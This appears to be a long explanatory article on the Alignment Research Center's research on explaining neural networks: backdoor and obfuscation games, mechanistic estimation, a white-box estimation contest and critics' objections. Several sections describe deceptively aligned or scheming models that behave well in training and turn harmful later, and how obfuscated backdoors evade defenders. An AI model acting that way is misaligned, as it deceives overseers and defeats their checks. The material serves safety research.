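A model that simulates 100 million cells will start with about 650 of these patterns. A program that examines 100 million random blocks will find about the same number. If a pattern is too rare for the program to find, it will hardly ever appear in the simulation, so it can't cause a strong correlation.

If training put the relevant structure into the weights, developers look for it during training. If the structure instead arises by chance when the model runs, they look for it with about as much computation as the model uses. Christiano conjectured that finding explanations never takes much more computation than finding and running the model. He claimed only that this looked plausible and that nobody at ARC had found a clear counterexample.

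### Whether any program could detect the tampering

ARC previously looked for a way to train a reporter to distinguish plans that protect the diamond from plans that fake the footage. It assumed that some reporter could do this with a feasible amount of compute, which Christiano says he had "mostly glossed over" because it seemed so uncontroversial. He calls this assumption the tractability of discrimination, and the corresponding claim about search the tractability of explanation.

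If discrimination is intractable, there is no efficient reporter for gradient descent to find. Training would then fail even if people could somehow label every plan correctly, including the ones that would fool any observer. An accurate predictor has to respond to tampering in some way, but an efficient program may still be unable to tell from the predictor's computation whether tampering occurred.

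ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the problem with a test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, the Fermat test picks a random smaller number *a* and checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Primes always pass. For example, 2⁷ = 128, which leaves the remainder 2 when divided by 7. Most other numbers usually fail. Dividing 2¹⁵ by 15 leaves the remainder 8, so 15 isn't prime.

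A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor, all happen to divide 560. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, since its only prime factor is itself.

Suppose an engineer needs a large prime with some other property, and uses a computer to search for numbers that have the property and pass the test. If the property is rare among primes but common among composite numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. In the SmartVault, primes correspond to plans that keep the diamond safe, Carmichael numbers to plans that tamper with the camera, and passing the test to footage of a diamond.

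Mathematicians have better tests that solve the engineer's problem. The Rabin-Miller test also checks smaller powers of *a*. When *n* is an odd prime, 1 and *n* − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by *n*. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67 when divided by 561, and 67² leaves 1, so 561 can't be prime.

ARC worries that training might find something like the Fermat test but be unable to find anything like the Rabin-Miller test. The better tests are somewhat more complicated, and mathematicians had none that handled Carmichael numbers until the 1970s. An automatic method for strengthening the Fermat test would have to find what they found without using any facts about numbers. Christiano thinks there may be a shortcut, a short list of changes that would turn the Fermat test into a stronger one, but he didn't have such a list.

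A predictor in this position would be very strange, because it would forecast the footage accurately and yet, in some sense, not "know" whether the diamond was in the room. ARC resists the argument that ELK hasn't failed if there is no knowledge to elicit, because the resulting plans could be just as disastrous and "knowledge" is too vague a word to excuse them.

In 2022 Christiano had no strong argument that either discrimination or explanation is tractable in the worst case, and no compelling counterexample to either. He didn't know of any behavior with two clearly different causes that no efficient program could tell apart. But he considered this weak evidence, partly because it is hard to say exactly when two causes count as different. He guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out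 undetected tampering. This doesn't imply an 80% chance that tampering is undetectable, because tampering may have features that make it easier to detect than other differences.

Researchers who study a network's internals face the same difficulty as ARC, because they also need an efficient way to recognize tampering. Debate might at least fail safely, by producing a less capable AI instead of one that tampers. ARC lists other options in case discrimination is intractable. Developers could protect the cameras so well that faking the footage is harder than guarding the diamond. They could also try to define what it means for an AI to understand a situation, then monitor whether their own AI does. These options depend on how hard real cameras are to fool and on what real models understand, so they would bring back the empirical assumptions that ARC wants to avoid.

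### What finished weights can hide

Finished weights could also be obfuscated, like the reporters that defeated some of the contest proposals. Cryptographers have a precise version of this called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient procedure can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This guarantee is slightly weaker than revealing nothing except the program's behavior, but it can hide a great deal. In 2021, cryptographers constructed such an obfuscator, with security that rests on well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

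Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, apply this to backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a program misbehave on a particular input, the trigger. They study a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a program *f*.
2. Someone picks the trigger at random.
3. The attacker writes a second program, *f**, which gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with *f* on almost every other input.
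4. The defender receives the code of either *f* with a random input or *f** with the trigger, and has to say which.

If *f** differs from *f* on few enough inputs, a defender with unlimited computation can win with high confidence. The defender trains several new programs on samples of the suspicious program's behavior and has them vote on the answer for the given input. The samples will rarely include the trigger, so the new programs tend to answer as *f* would.

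A defender with limited computation can lose. In the paper's construction, *f* uses a secret key to turn each input into a bit that looks random. The attacker changes the bit for the trigger, alters the key so that it no longer reveals the original bit, and obfuscates the result. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

This result doesn't apply to some kinds of program, such as decision trees, which answer by following a path of yes-no questions. If the tree isn't too large and the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check the length of the path, because an input that takes an unusually long path is probably the trigger. But a backdoor can sometimes be hidden without cryptography. The paper includes a logical formula with a backdoor for a single input. Every gate in the formula receives every combination of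 inputs at least one time in eight, so a defender who looked for unusual activity at the gates would not find the backdoor.

The backdoor stands for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and badly once it finds signs that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction. It says a looser kind of obfuscation is much more plausible in trained networks, since researchers still can't understand most of what happens inside them. The analogy is also imperfect because a deceptive model would choose its own triggers by reasoning about its situation, whereas the trigger in the game is random.

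In ARC's builder-breaker game, the breaker can still use the theorem to make a strong reply to any strategy that examines only the finished weights. The breaker can describe a network with obfuscated weights, no matter how unlikely training is to produce one.

### Watching the structure form

ARC's answer is to watch training. Someone who saw two primes being multiplied doesn't have to factor the product. Similarly, a defender who had the attacker's original key could calculate the correct bit for the trigger and see that the program gives the wrong one.

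The Alignment Research Center's June 2026 overview describes how this might work for a neural network. Whenever the network learns something, developers add it to the explanation. Suppose a model learns that some chemicals would make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer, and no human knows this yet. If the model planned to do harm with these chemicals, an estimate based on the explanation should reflect the danger. According to the overview, extracting every such fact from a finished model is infeasible, but developers can probably extract them during training.

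This would require developers to build the explanation from the beginning of pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text, and to make it general enough to cover the specific behaviors that later training produces. Matolcsi finds this daunting. He also considers a company that has stopped training models from scratch and only refines a base model it created years earlier. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan unworkable, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. A method that worked on finished weights would avoid this difficulty, but obfuscation is most effective in that case.

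ARC's answer also assumes that structure forms in steps small enough for the search to follow. If a small change to the weights required a huge change to the explanation, the search could fall behind and never catch up. This resembles ARC's counterexample to training a series of reporters, in which a predictor switches to a new way of predicting with no obvious intermediate steps. That counterexample doesn't carry over directly, because an explanation doesn't have to translate the new method into human concepts. A breaker would need a network whose structure changes faster than the explanation can.

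Seeing everything that happens in training may not be enough either. The attacker in the backdoor game has a key that a defender could use, but gradient descent doesn't produce an explicit one. A complete record of the data and every weight update contains all the information that produced the network, but extracting the useful part could take a lot of computation. ARC says only that information about training can "perhaps" make detection feasible in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the attacker built the program, to test whether this helps.

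### The odds in 2026

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not too much harder than finding it. He calls this claim a bold hypothesis about scaling laws and the much riskier of his two bets.

His main reason for optimism is the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them, all by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviors, so perhaps it can also find the explanations. This would avoid the problem that made automated science fail in the builder-breaker game, where gradient descent found the predictor but people had to understand it.

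The history is less encouraging about how hard explanations are to find. The Fermat test worked well for a long time before anyone had a fast test that also handled Carmichael numbers, and mathematicians still have no simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture. Training can also teach a network that something works without teaching it why. For example, a chess network could learn from the results of many games that losing its queen is disastrous. ARC wants to derive how much losing the queen lowers the network's chance of winning, more accurately than someone could estimate it by playing games. Christiano expects this to be about as hard for a chess network as for a language model, except that chess avoids some problems with unknown inputs.

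ARC's plan has become more definite since Matolcsi criticized it. In early 2025, the search for explanations was supposed to select what to explain within its budget, and he worried that it would waste the budget on things the model hadn't learned. ARC now hopes that for a network with a trillion parameters, one explanation of roughly the same size can answer typical questions. A very specific question that takes *n* bits to state may need another *n* bits of advice. The explanation would cover only what the network has learned, and the estimator would handle the remaining detail by computing for longer.

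Matolcsi gave the ambitious plan about a 0% chance of working, while by his account ARC's researchers usually gave it 10–20%. He was judging the older version, and has since said that he doesn't follow the work closely enough to assess the new one. But much of his pessimism came from the gap between ARC's goals and its results, which is still large. Christiano acknowledges that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies.

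His forecasts about the other parts of the plan were also too optimistic. In 2022 he expected significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on checking whether a behavior occurred because of one. By early 2025 ARC had deprioritized the general formal language, and it wrote in its 2026 overview that nobody has turned the check into a well-defined conjecture. This is a reason to be cautious about the search, which he expected to be harder.

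### Whether failure would be visible

The claim that explanations can be found with a feasible amount of compute can be a mathematical conjecture or an empirical bet, depending on its scope. In 2022, Christiano aimed for a conjecture that, for *every* model, finding an explanation takes little more compute than finding and running the model. If this is true for all possible training processes, it doesn't matter what real networks learn. The 2026 version is about how the required compute grows for the behaviors that gradient descent finds. Researchers would probably support it by measuring this compute on small networks and extrapolating to larger ones, which makes it an empirical bet.

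If ARC loses this bet, its research will have failed, but the failure may not be dangerous. If the search is too expensive, developers will run out of budget before their estimates match the network's measured performance. They will then know that they have no good explanation, and won't rely on one unless they ignore the evidence. Even if the cost jumps unexpectedly at a larger scale, they should notice during training, though they may have spent a lot of money by then.

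Finding an explanation that looks complete but leaves out something important would be worse. In the backdoor game, *f* and *f** can agree on every input except the trigger, so an explanation that accounts for all the measured performance of *f* would seem to account for *f** as well. Matolcsi makes a similar point about scheming in replies to comments on his post. He argues that the search has to reliably explain the scheming, even though scheming contributes nothing to the model's performance in training, without also using up its resources on everything else that is irrelevant to performance.

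A commenter who defends ARC's approach argues that a model arrives at deception by reasoning, rather than picking it up from data as a brute fact. An explanation that accounts for everything the model learns in training should therefore include that reasoning. This is a good reply if the explanation is that complete, but matching the model's measured performance wouldn't prove that it is. Researchers could train backdoors into some networks and check whether the explanations reveal them. Success would be encouraging, but it would only cover the kinds of backdoor that people know how to plant. Without a proof that the search for explanations misses nothing important, a developer who trusted an explanation would still be betting that training hadn't produced some other kind of backdoor.

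## Tests of estimates made from a network's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can't yet test its plan on a model that might be deceiving people. But it can estimate some average of a network's behavior from the weights and compare the error with that of random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns this comparison into a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Before then, ARC had no specific benchmark for when an estimate was good enough.

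### Three conditions, each one in a million

Suppose developers have a detector that flags catastrophic outputs, and they want to train a model until it almost never triggers the detector. They need to know how often it does so now. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, the detector flags an output only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and someone who understands the model knows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

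10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Developers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see a single catastrophe. If they measure each of the three conditions separately, they need about a million inputs per condition, or 3 million in total. The resulting estimate is rough, because a million inputs have a 37% chance of containing no case of a given condition. With 100 million inputs per condition, they would usually estimate each probability to within about 10%, and the total of 300 million is still far less than 10¹⁸.

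The saving requires the three conditions to be independent. If a single plan inside the model brought about all three, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate. Measuring each condition separately would give the same results as if they were independent. Developers therefore need an explanation of the model that would reveal such a plan.

### The matching sampling principle

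Averaging a network's outputs on *N* random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *N*. This error is the standard to match under the principle, with *N* written as 1/ε², where ε is the error that people are willing to tolerate.

Let *M* be a type of network with parameters θ. It takes a context *c* and a random input *x*, and we want its average output over *x*. According to the principle, every *M* has an estimator *G*, and every choice of θ has an explanation π that is at most proportional to θ in length. For any ε, *G* then meets three conditions:

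1. Its running time is at most proportional to (1/ε²) × the time the network takes to run once.
2. On average over random contexts, its error is no worse than sampling's:
   E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))].
3. It is mechanistic.

For ε = 0.01, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network, and its squared error can be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance. The context prevents cheating, because without it π could contain the average and *G* could copy it.

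Sampling meets the first two conditions, so only the third, that the estimator be mechanistic, rules it out. As in the Liouville function example, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that unseen outputs resemble the ones it has seen, but ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic." ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its research, but outsiders can hardly prove or refute a claim that depends on those opinions.

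ARC believes the principle because sampling can only reveal a bias that exists, and a bias too large to be chance should have an explanation. Suppose a circuit takes 100 input bits and seems likely to output 1 half the time, but actually does so 49% of the time. Sampling about 10,000 inputs can detect the difference. Perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. Given an explanation that the other 90 bits don't matter, the estimator can get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations.

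The same example shows why ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling in general. If the estimator has time to check just 512 combinations, it must treat the rest as coin flips, and its squared error is about a quarter of sampling's, which is not a dramatic improvement. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they contain more structure to exploit.

The principle is only that a good explanation exists. A second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", also requires a program that finds it. For any training procedure, there should be an explaining procedure that sees the same random choices, takes time at most proportional to training time, and produces an explanation that works on average over training runs. If explaining takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. This version is much closer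 to what developers need, but there is much less evidence for it.

ARC also hoped that a mechanistic estimator could always do strictly better than sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on December 4 that this is false. The conjecture required the estimator to have a finite "cumulative squared error". Sampling has an infinite one, because its squared error falls as 1/*N* and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The researchers found estimators that achieve the required logarithmic speedup for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model, working with ARC, found a counterexample to the general claim and proved that it holds.

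The result doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, which never required a strict improvement. It is harder to reconcile with a footnote in *Returning to ARC*, where Christiano describes ARC's "bold conjecture" that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on *all* problems. The result also shows that precise versions of ARC's beliefs can be refuted. The stronger conjecture was probably easier to attack because its accuracy requirement already excludes ordinary sampling, whatever "mechanistic" means.

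### Following a distribution through a network

ARC has tested the principle most thoroughly on multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to each sum, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with random weights, as they are before training, and estimates their average output for normally distributed inputs.

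Their method, cumulant propagation, doesn't run a single input through the network. It tracks summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The method works as follows:

1. Choose the highest order *K* to track. At the input, every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
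2. At each weighted sum, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a polynomial that fits it best where the neuron's values are most likely to fall. Use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants after the ReLU, leaving out terms that should be small.
4. Continue to the last layer and return the estimated means.

For example, suppose a neuron adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, where the inputs are independent standard normals. The sum has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the mean after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This formula is exact, while an estimate from 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

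Later layers are harder because a ReLU's outputs are no longer normally distributed. But each neuron in the next layer adds up many of these outputs, and in a wide network that sum is close to normal. The third- and higher-order cumulants correct for the remaining difference. Cumulant propagation should therefore work best in wide networks and become less accurate as errors build up over many layers.

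The simplest version of the method fails even in wide networks. The covariance between two neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single neuron doesn't, so the terms left out in step 3 aren't always small. Wu and colleagues add a correction for cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell with width.

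### Results on random networks

For networks of fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that the squared error of their method falls at least as fast as 1/*n*ᴷ, where *n* is the width and *K* is the order of the method. At order 3, doubling the width should cut the error by a factor of about eight. When the required error is small enough, their fastest version needs roughly *n* times less computation than sampling. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, but Wu and colleagues expect them to extend to others such as ReLU.

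The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, the researchers ran about 17 billion random inputs through the networks. At width 256 and with equal computation, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for networks with 2 hidden layers, and about 10–100 times less for networks with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they became less accurate than sampling when *K* reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement that spreads samples more evenly, reduced sampling's error by a factor of only about 1–10.

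These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current code, a small fraction of these operations takes most of the running time. Wu and colleagues think better programming could fix this.

Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last ReLU so that a neuron outputs 1 if its value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the neuron's average output is a small probability. They gave the method about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it beat every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

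This is strong evidence that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling in a setting where sampling was the obvious choice. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence to other random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. But none of these problems has learned parameters, so the explanation π is empty. Success therefore supports ARC's default estimator without testing whether anyone can find learned structure. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the network, which he expects to be much harder.

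### Rare outputs in language models

ARC tried to estimate rare behavior in trained networks before it turned to random ones. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied small language models in a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They chose a distribution of inputs and tried to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular, very unlikely token.

One group of methods, activation extrapolation, runs ordinary inputs through the model and fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives each token. It then uses the tail of the distribution to estimate how often a rare token would score highest, even if it never did in the sample. Hilton explains in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that these methods did better than plain sampling, but they did worse than importance sampling.

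Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for how much the search overrepresents them. If the search makes a certain kind of input 100,000 times more common than normal, each such input that produces the rare token counts as only 1/100,000 of a case. This works well when a search can find the relevant inputs, and developers who only want the best estimate today should probably use it.

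It can't replace explanations in the cases that worry ARC most. *Competing with sampling* mentions a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Developers can't search for inputs that contain the factors, but they still want to train the behavior away. Activation extrapolation might not help either, because the scores on ordinary inputs may not indicate what the model does when it sees the factors. The study is therefore a warning about these white-box methods, but only weak evidence about full mechanistic estimates, which it didn't test.

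### Small trained networks

Training can make cumulant propagation less accurate. In a random network, low-order cumulants are usually the largest, so leaving out the others adds little error. Training might produce weights for which the high-order cumulants matter most.

In 2025 ARC began studying a network with some learned structure. It has one very wide hidden layer, and only the second layer of weights is trained. The explanation supplies tables of coefficients describing the function the network computes, and ARC believes a program could learn these tables alongside gradient descent. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from the tables. ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases. *Competing with sampling* calls this substantial progress in "a fairly narrow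 setting".

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network. They trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, using estimates of the student's average error instead of samples. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training that used similar computation. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the student learns, because the method has good guarantees only for random weights. A larger version of this experiment could show how quickly an estimator without an explanation loses accuracy during training.

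ARC's AlgZoo is a more direct test of whether researchers can explain what training produces. It is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. When ARC released the collection, the largest network it thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, it had not fully understood one with 432 parameters. Christiano's later remark that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies suggests that this remains a problem. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) also says that good white-box estimates are hard to design for trained networks, "even for tiny models".

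This is the most worrying evidence so far about ARC's second bet, that explanations are feasible to find. Networks this small take little compute to study, researchers can record every step of their training, and nobody has tried to hide anything in them. But ARC doesn't yet have the automatic search that its plan requires, so these failures don't show that such a search would fail. Tiny networks may also be unexpectedly hard to explain for their size, because the approximations that help in wide networks don't apply to them.

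### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions, opened a public contest to improve on cumulant propagation. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. They can use any method, including sampling, and can have AI write the code.

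A software library counts the arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget that the program used, with a minimum share so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little computation. A program that exceeds the budget on a network is scored as if it had predicted zero for that network. The organizers decide the final ranking on new networks to discourage programs tuned to the public ones.

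The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers, each 256 neurons wide. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) says that the depth increased to 32 layers for the first $50,000 in prizes. This proved too deep for cumulant propagation. *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant's survey of the published entries, reports that a version using only the first two orders had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The gain from adding the third order fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, where the method also became unstable.

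The published entries that did well mostly ran inputs through the network, but chose or combined them cleverly. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), skye_nygaard used a fixed set of directions, spaced so evenly that averaging over them gives exact answers for simple polynomials. This scored 4.2 times better than a standard sampling reference. The method uses no randomness, but it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it still relies on the chosen inputs' outputs being representative of the rest.

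Some contestants used propagation to improve sampling. If the sampled inputs produce a higher average in a middle layer than propagation predicts, the program adjusts its final estimate to compensate. The census reports that one entry reduced its error by a factor of 2.39 this way. It also notes that the leading contestants had published nothing, so it can't show what the best methods were. But the organizers say in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

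For Phase 2, which had another $100,000 in prizes, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. They said they did this to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The budget was about 2.2 trillion operations per network, enough to run roughly 65,000 inputs through it. This changed the results a great deal. In September, 504aldo, a contestant then in around tenth place, reported in *Everything we tried* that an order-3 cumulant method scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. The leading entries scored roughly twice as well as that, though 504aldo didn't know how they worked.

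Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (depth/width)ᴷ.

| Test | Width | Layers | Depth/width | Cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 2 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | About 10–100 times better |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Worse once the order reaches 4 |
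| Challenge, Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Worse than the best sampling methods |
| Challenge, Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | About 200 times better, according to 504aldo |

At order 3, lowering the ratio from 1/8 to 1/64 would reduce this bound by a factor of 512. The success in Phase 2 therefore came largely from the choice of networks and doesn't show that anyone has solved the problem of depth. Contestants did, however, make the method efficient enough for a larger network. According to 504aldo, the published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the entire budget, while the improved one used about a quarter of it.

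Some of this progress is less mechanistic than it looks. 504aldo roughly halved the error with a step that estimates part of the fourth-order cumulants from the covariances, using one number per layer. 504aldo fitted these numbers to eight sample networks and doesn't know why the relationship holds. This is legitimate in a contest, but a pattern found in eight random networks might not hold in a trained one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) seems to have anticipated the problem. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC offers separate prizes for new mechanistic ideas and explains that it is less interested in tuned constants or heavy use of sampling.

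Phase 2 closed on October 17, and the organizers don't appear to have published the final ranking. The September scores are provisional because they come from the public networks.

### Results that would count against the plan

ARC's approach could still be viable if it lost a contest on random networks. Developers who only want an ordinary average can use whichever method is most accurate. The deep networks of Phase 1 would seriously challenge the matching sampling principle if someone proved that no mechanistic estimator could match sampling on them, or if years of good attempts failed. Wu and colleagues don't know whether mechanistic estimators can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or on narrow networks when the tolerated error becomes very small.

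Random recurrent networks would be an even harder test. They use the same weights at every step and can in principle carry out any computation, so complicated structure is much more likely to arise in them by chance. ARC thinks an estimator for these networks could be major progress toward the general principle. If estimators keep failing on them, that would suggest the success so far depends on the simplicity of wide perceptrons.

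The most damaging result for the whole plan would come from trained networks. Researchers could give a search program the full record of a small network's training and several times the computation that the training used. If its estimates were still worse than sampling, and the gap grew with network size, this would be good evidence that explaining a behavior is much harder than training it. Failure on one network could be due to a poor search program, so the result would have to hold for several programs and tasks.

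A successful test would also have to include behavior that sampling misses, such as a planted backdoor. If the explanation could predict only the network's ordinary accuracy, it would let developers estimate with less compute what they can already measure by sampling.

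## Where facts about the outside world enter the explanation

In ARC's tests on random networks, the researchers choose the distribution of inputs, so finding the network's average output is a purely mathematical problem. A language model's behavior also depends on what people have written. Matolcsi thinks this dependence is where ARC's plan is most likely to fail. He says that during his time at ARC, it often set aside its hardest questions until it could deal with this problem. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections to ARC's plan.

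### Brute facts and good behavior

If someone types "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The weights reflect only that the second word usually follows the first in the training data. They don't contain the history behind that pattern, such as why Obama won the 2008 US presidential election. Matolcsi calls the pattern an empirical regularity, and an explanation of the network has to take it as given.

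The danger is that an explanation takes too much as given. Suppose a model behaves well in tests whenever the prompt asks it to. If the search for explanations can record this as one more regularity in the data, it does not have to find the cause. The resulting explanation would be the same for an honest model as for one that behaves well now in order to gain power later. Developers would be relying on test results again, which is the empirical bet that explanations are supposed to replace.

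An ARC researcher replied in 2025 that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would be valuable even without ARC's larger plan. After talking to others, the researcher agreed with Matolcsi that the question arises in every realistic alignment application, because any model that poses a serious alignment problem will have learned from real data.

A commenter suggested a way to make the question formal. A generative network could turn random numbers into realistic inputs, and a second network could judge which of the model's outputs are catastrophic. The frequency of catastrophes would then be a mathematical fact about the three networks. But the generative network must learn from real data, so someone would have to explain its behavior too, and the commenter accepted that this brings back the original problem.

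### Apples, the Moon and gravity

Even if ARC could tell which facts need explaining, it would have to decide how much effort to put into explaining each one. In early 2025 it planned to give the search a fixed amount of computation and score it higher for explaining important things.

Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory that connects the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. If the score rewarded such connections, the search could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned, before it reached anything related to deception. Rediscovering it could take arbitrarily more computation than training the model.

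Matolcsi doubts that anyone can separate a model's reasoning from its knowledge of the world, which would be necessary to restrict the search to the reasoning. Some of that knowledge is also relevant to safety. For example, a model waiting for a signal to start a coup has some expectation of how likely that signal is. And a model's reasoning, like human psychology, may be full of quirks that the model can't explain either. Matolcsi isn't sure that the natural solution, explaining only what the model itself understands, means anything, and it certainly means nothing for a tiny network that finds the second-largest number in a list.

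ARC also considered working backward from harm to decide which parts of a model to explain. Suppose a weaker, trusted model can recognize a stronger model's catastrophic actions if it thinks about each one for a very long time. Researchers could treat the two models as a single system, ask why it rarely reports a catastrophe, and explain the parts of the stronger model that affect the answer. Matolcsi knew of no concrete way to find those parts. In his worst case, the stronger model is a chess network and the trusted one searches through every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to steps of the search.

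### Learning only facts about the data

Christiano answered these objections in 2026 in the comments on Matolcsi's post. His answer relies on ARC's newer aim, which is to explain everything computational and take only facts about outside data as given.

In his view, this removes the need to ration effort among explanations, because ARC would build up an account of all the structure that training puts into the model. The problem returns in a milder form when ARC decides which facts about the data to learn. Christiano would like to learn roughly what the model learned. He reasons that gradient descent teaches a model things because they lower its loss, so a description of the data good enough to predict the loss should include everything the model could have picked up. In Matolcsi's example, the falling apples and the orbiting Moon could then be separate entries, and nothing would require the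 search to connect them.

Good behavior is different because it isn't a simple fact about the data. To restate "this model always behaves well when asked" as a fact about the data, someone would have to describe a procedure such as drawing an example at random, running the model on it, and drawing again if the model misbehaves. This description is about as long as the model itself, while the fact about "Obama" takes up very few parameters. ARC hopes to find a huge collection of such simple facts and derive the model's performance from them. It would then need only a preference for simpler facts, not a rule for which facts may go unexplained.

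If someone trains a network on the values of a randomly chosen function, the explanation can only list those values, because there is nothing simpler to find. Christiano isn't worried about such cases, because a misaligned model must be doing interesting work internally, such as planning and drawing inferences, and the results of that work are computational facts that ARC would explain.

This answers Matolcsi's main example well, but it has two weak points. First, a search for explanations can use the model's weights, so if a description of the data can refer to them, "data on which this model behaves well" becomes a very short description. ARC would have to prevent this. Second, the data can really depend on the model. If developers use an earlier version of a model to filter the examples on which they train and test the next one, "draw again if the model misbehaves" is close to the truth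 about where the data came from. Christiano says that no learning system would adopt such a complicated hypothesis, but this is convincing only if the model had no part in producing the data.

He says that this isn't ARC's main focus and that ARC could test it fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. That order makes sense, but until then there is almost no evidence about whether the separation works.

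### Tools and other agents

Many AI systems run code, search the web and talk to people. An explanation of why such a system succeeds has to cover why the code runs correctly and what is on the web, and the system's weights contain only part of this information. When Matolcsi was at ARC, the hope was that the explanation would contain as much information about these things as the model does. He never understood how this fits with ARC's wish to explain why the system actually succeeds, rather than why it predicts that it will.

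Christiano replies that the explanation will include facts about the environment, such as that a calculator gives accurate results. ARC would learn these facts with ordinary machine learning, by training a model to predict them. ARC would therefore be explaining the actual success, given a learned description of the tools, and the explanation will be wrong if that description is wrong.

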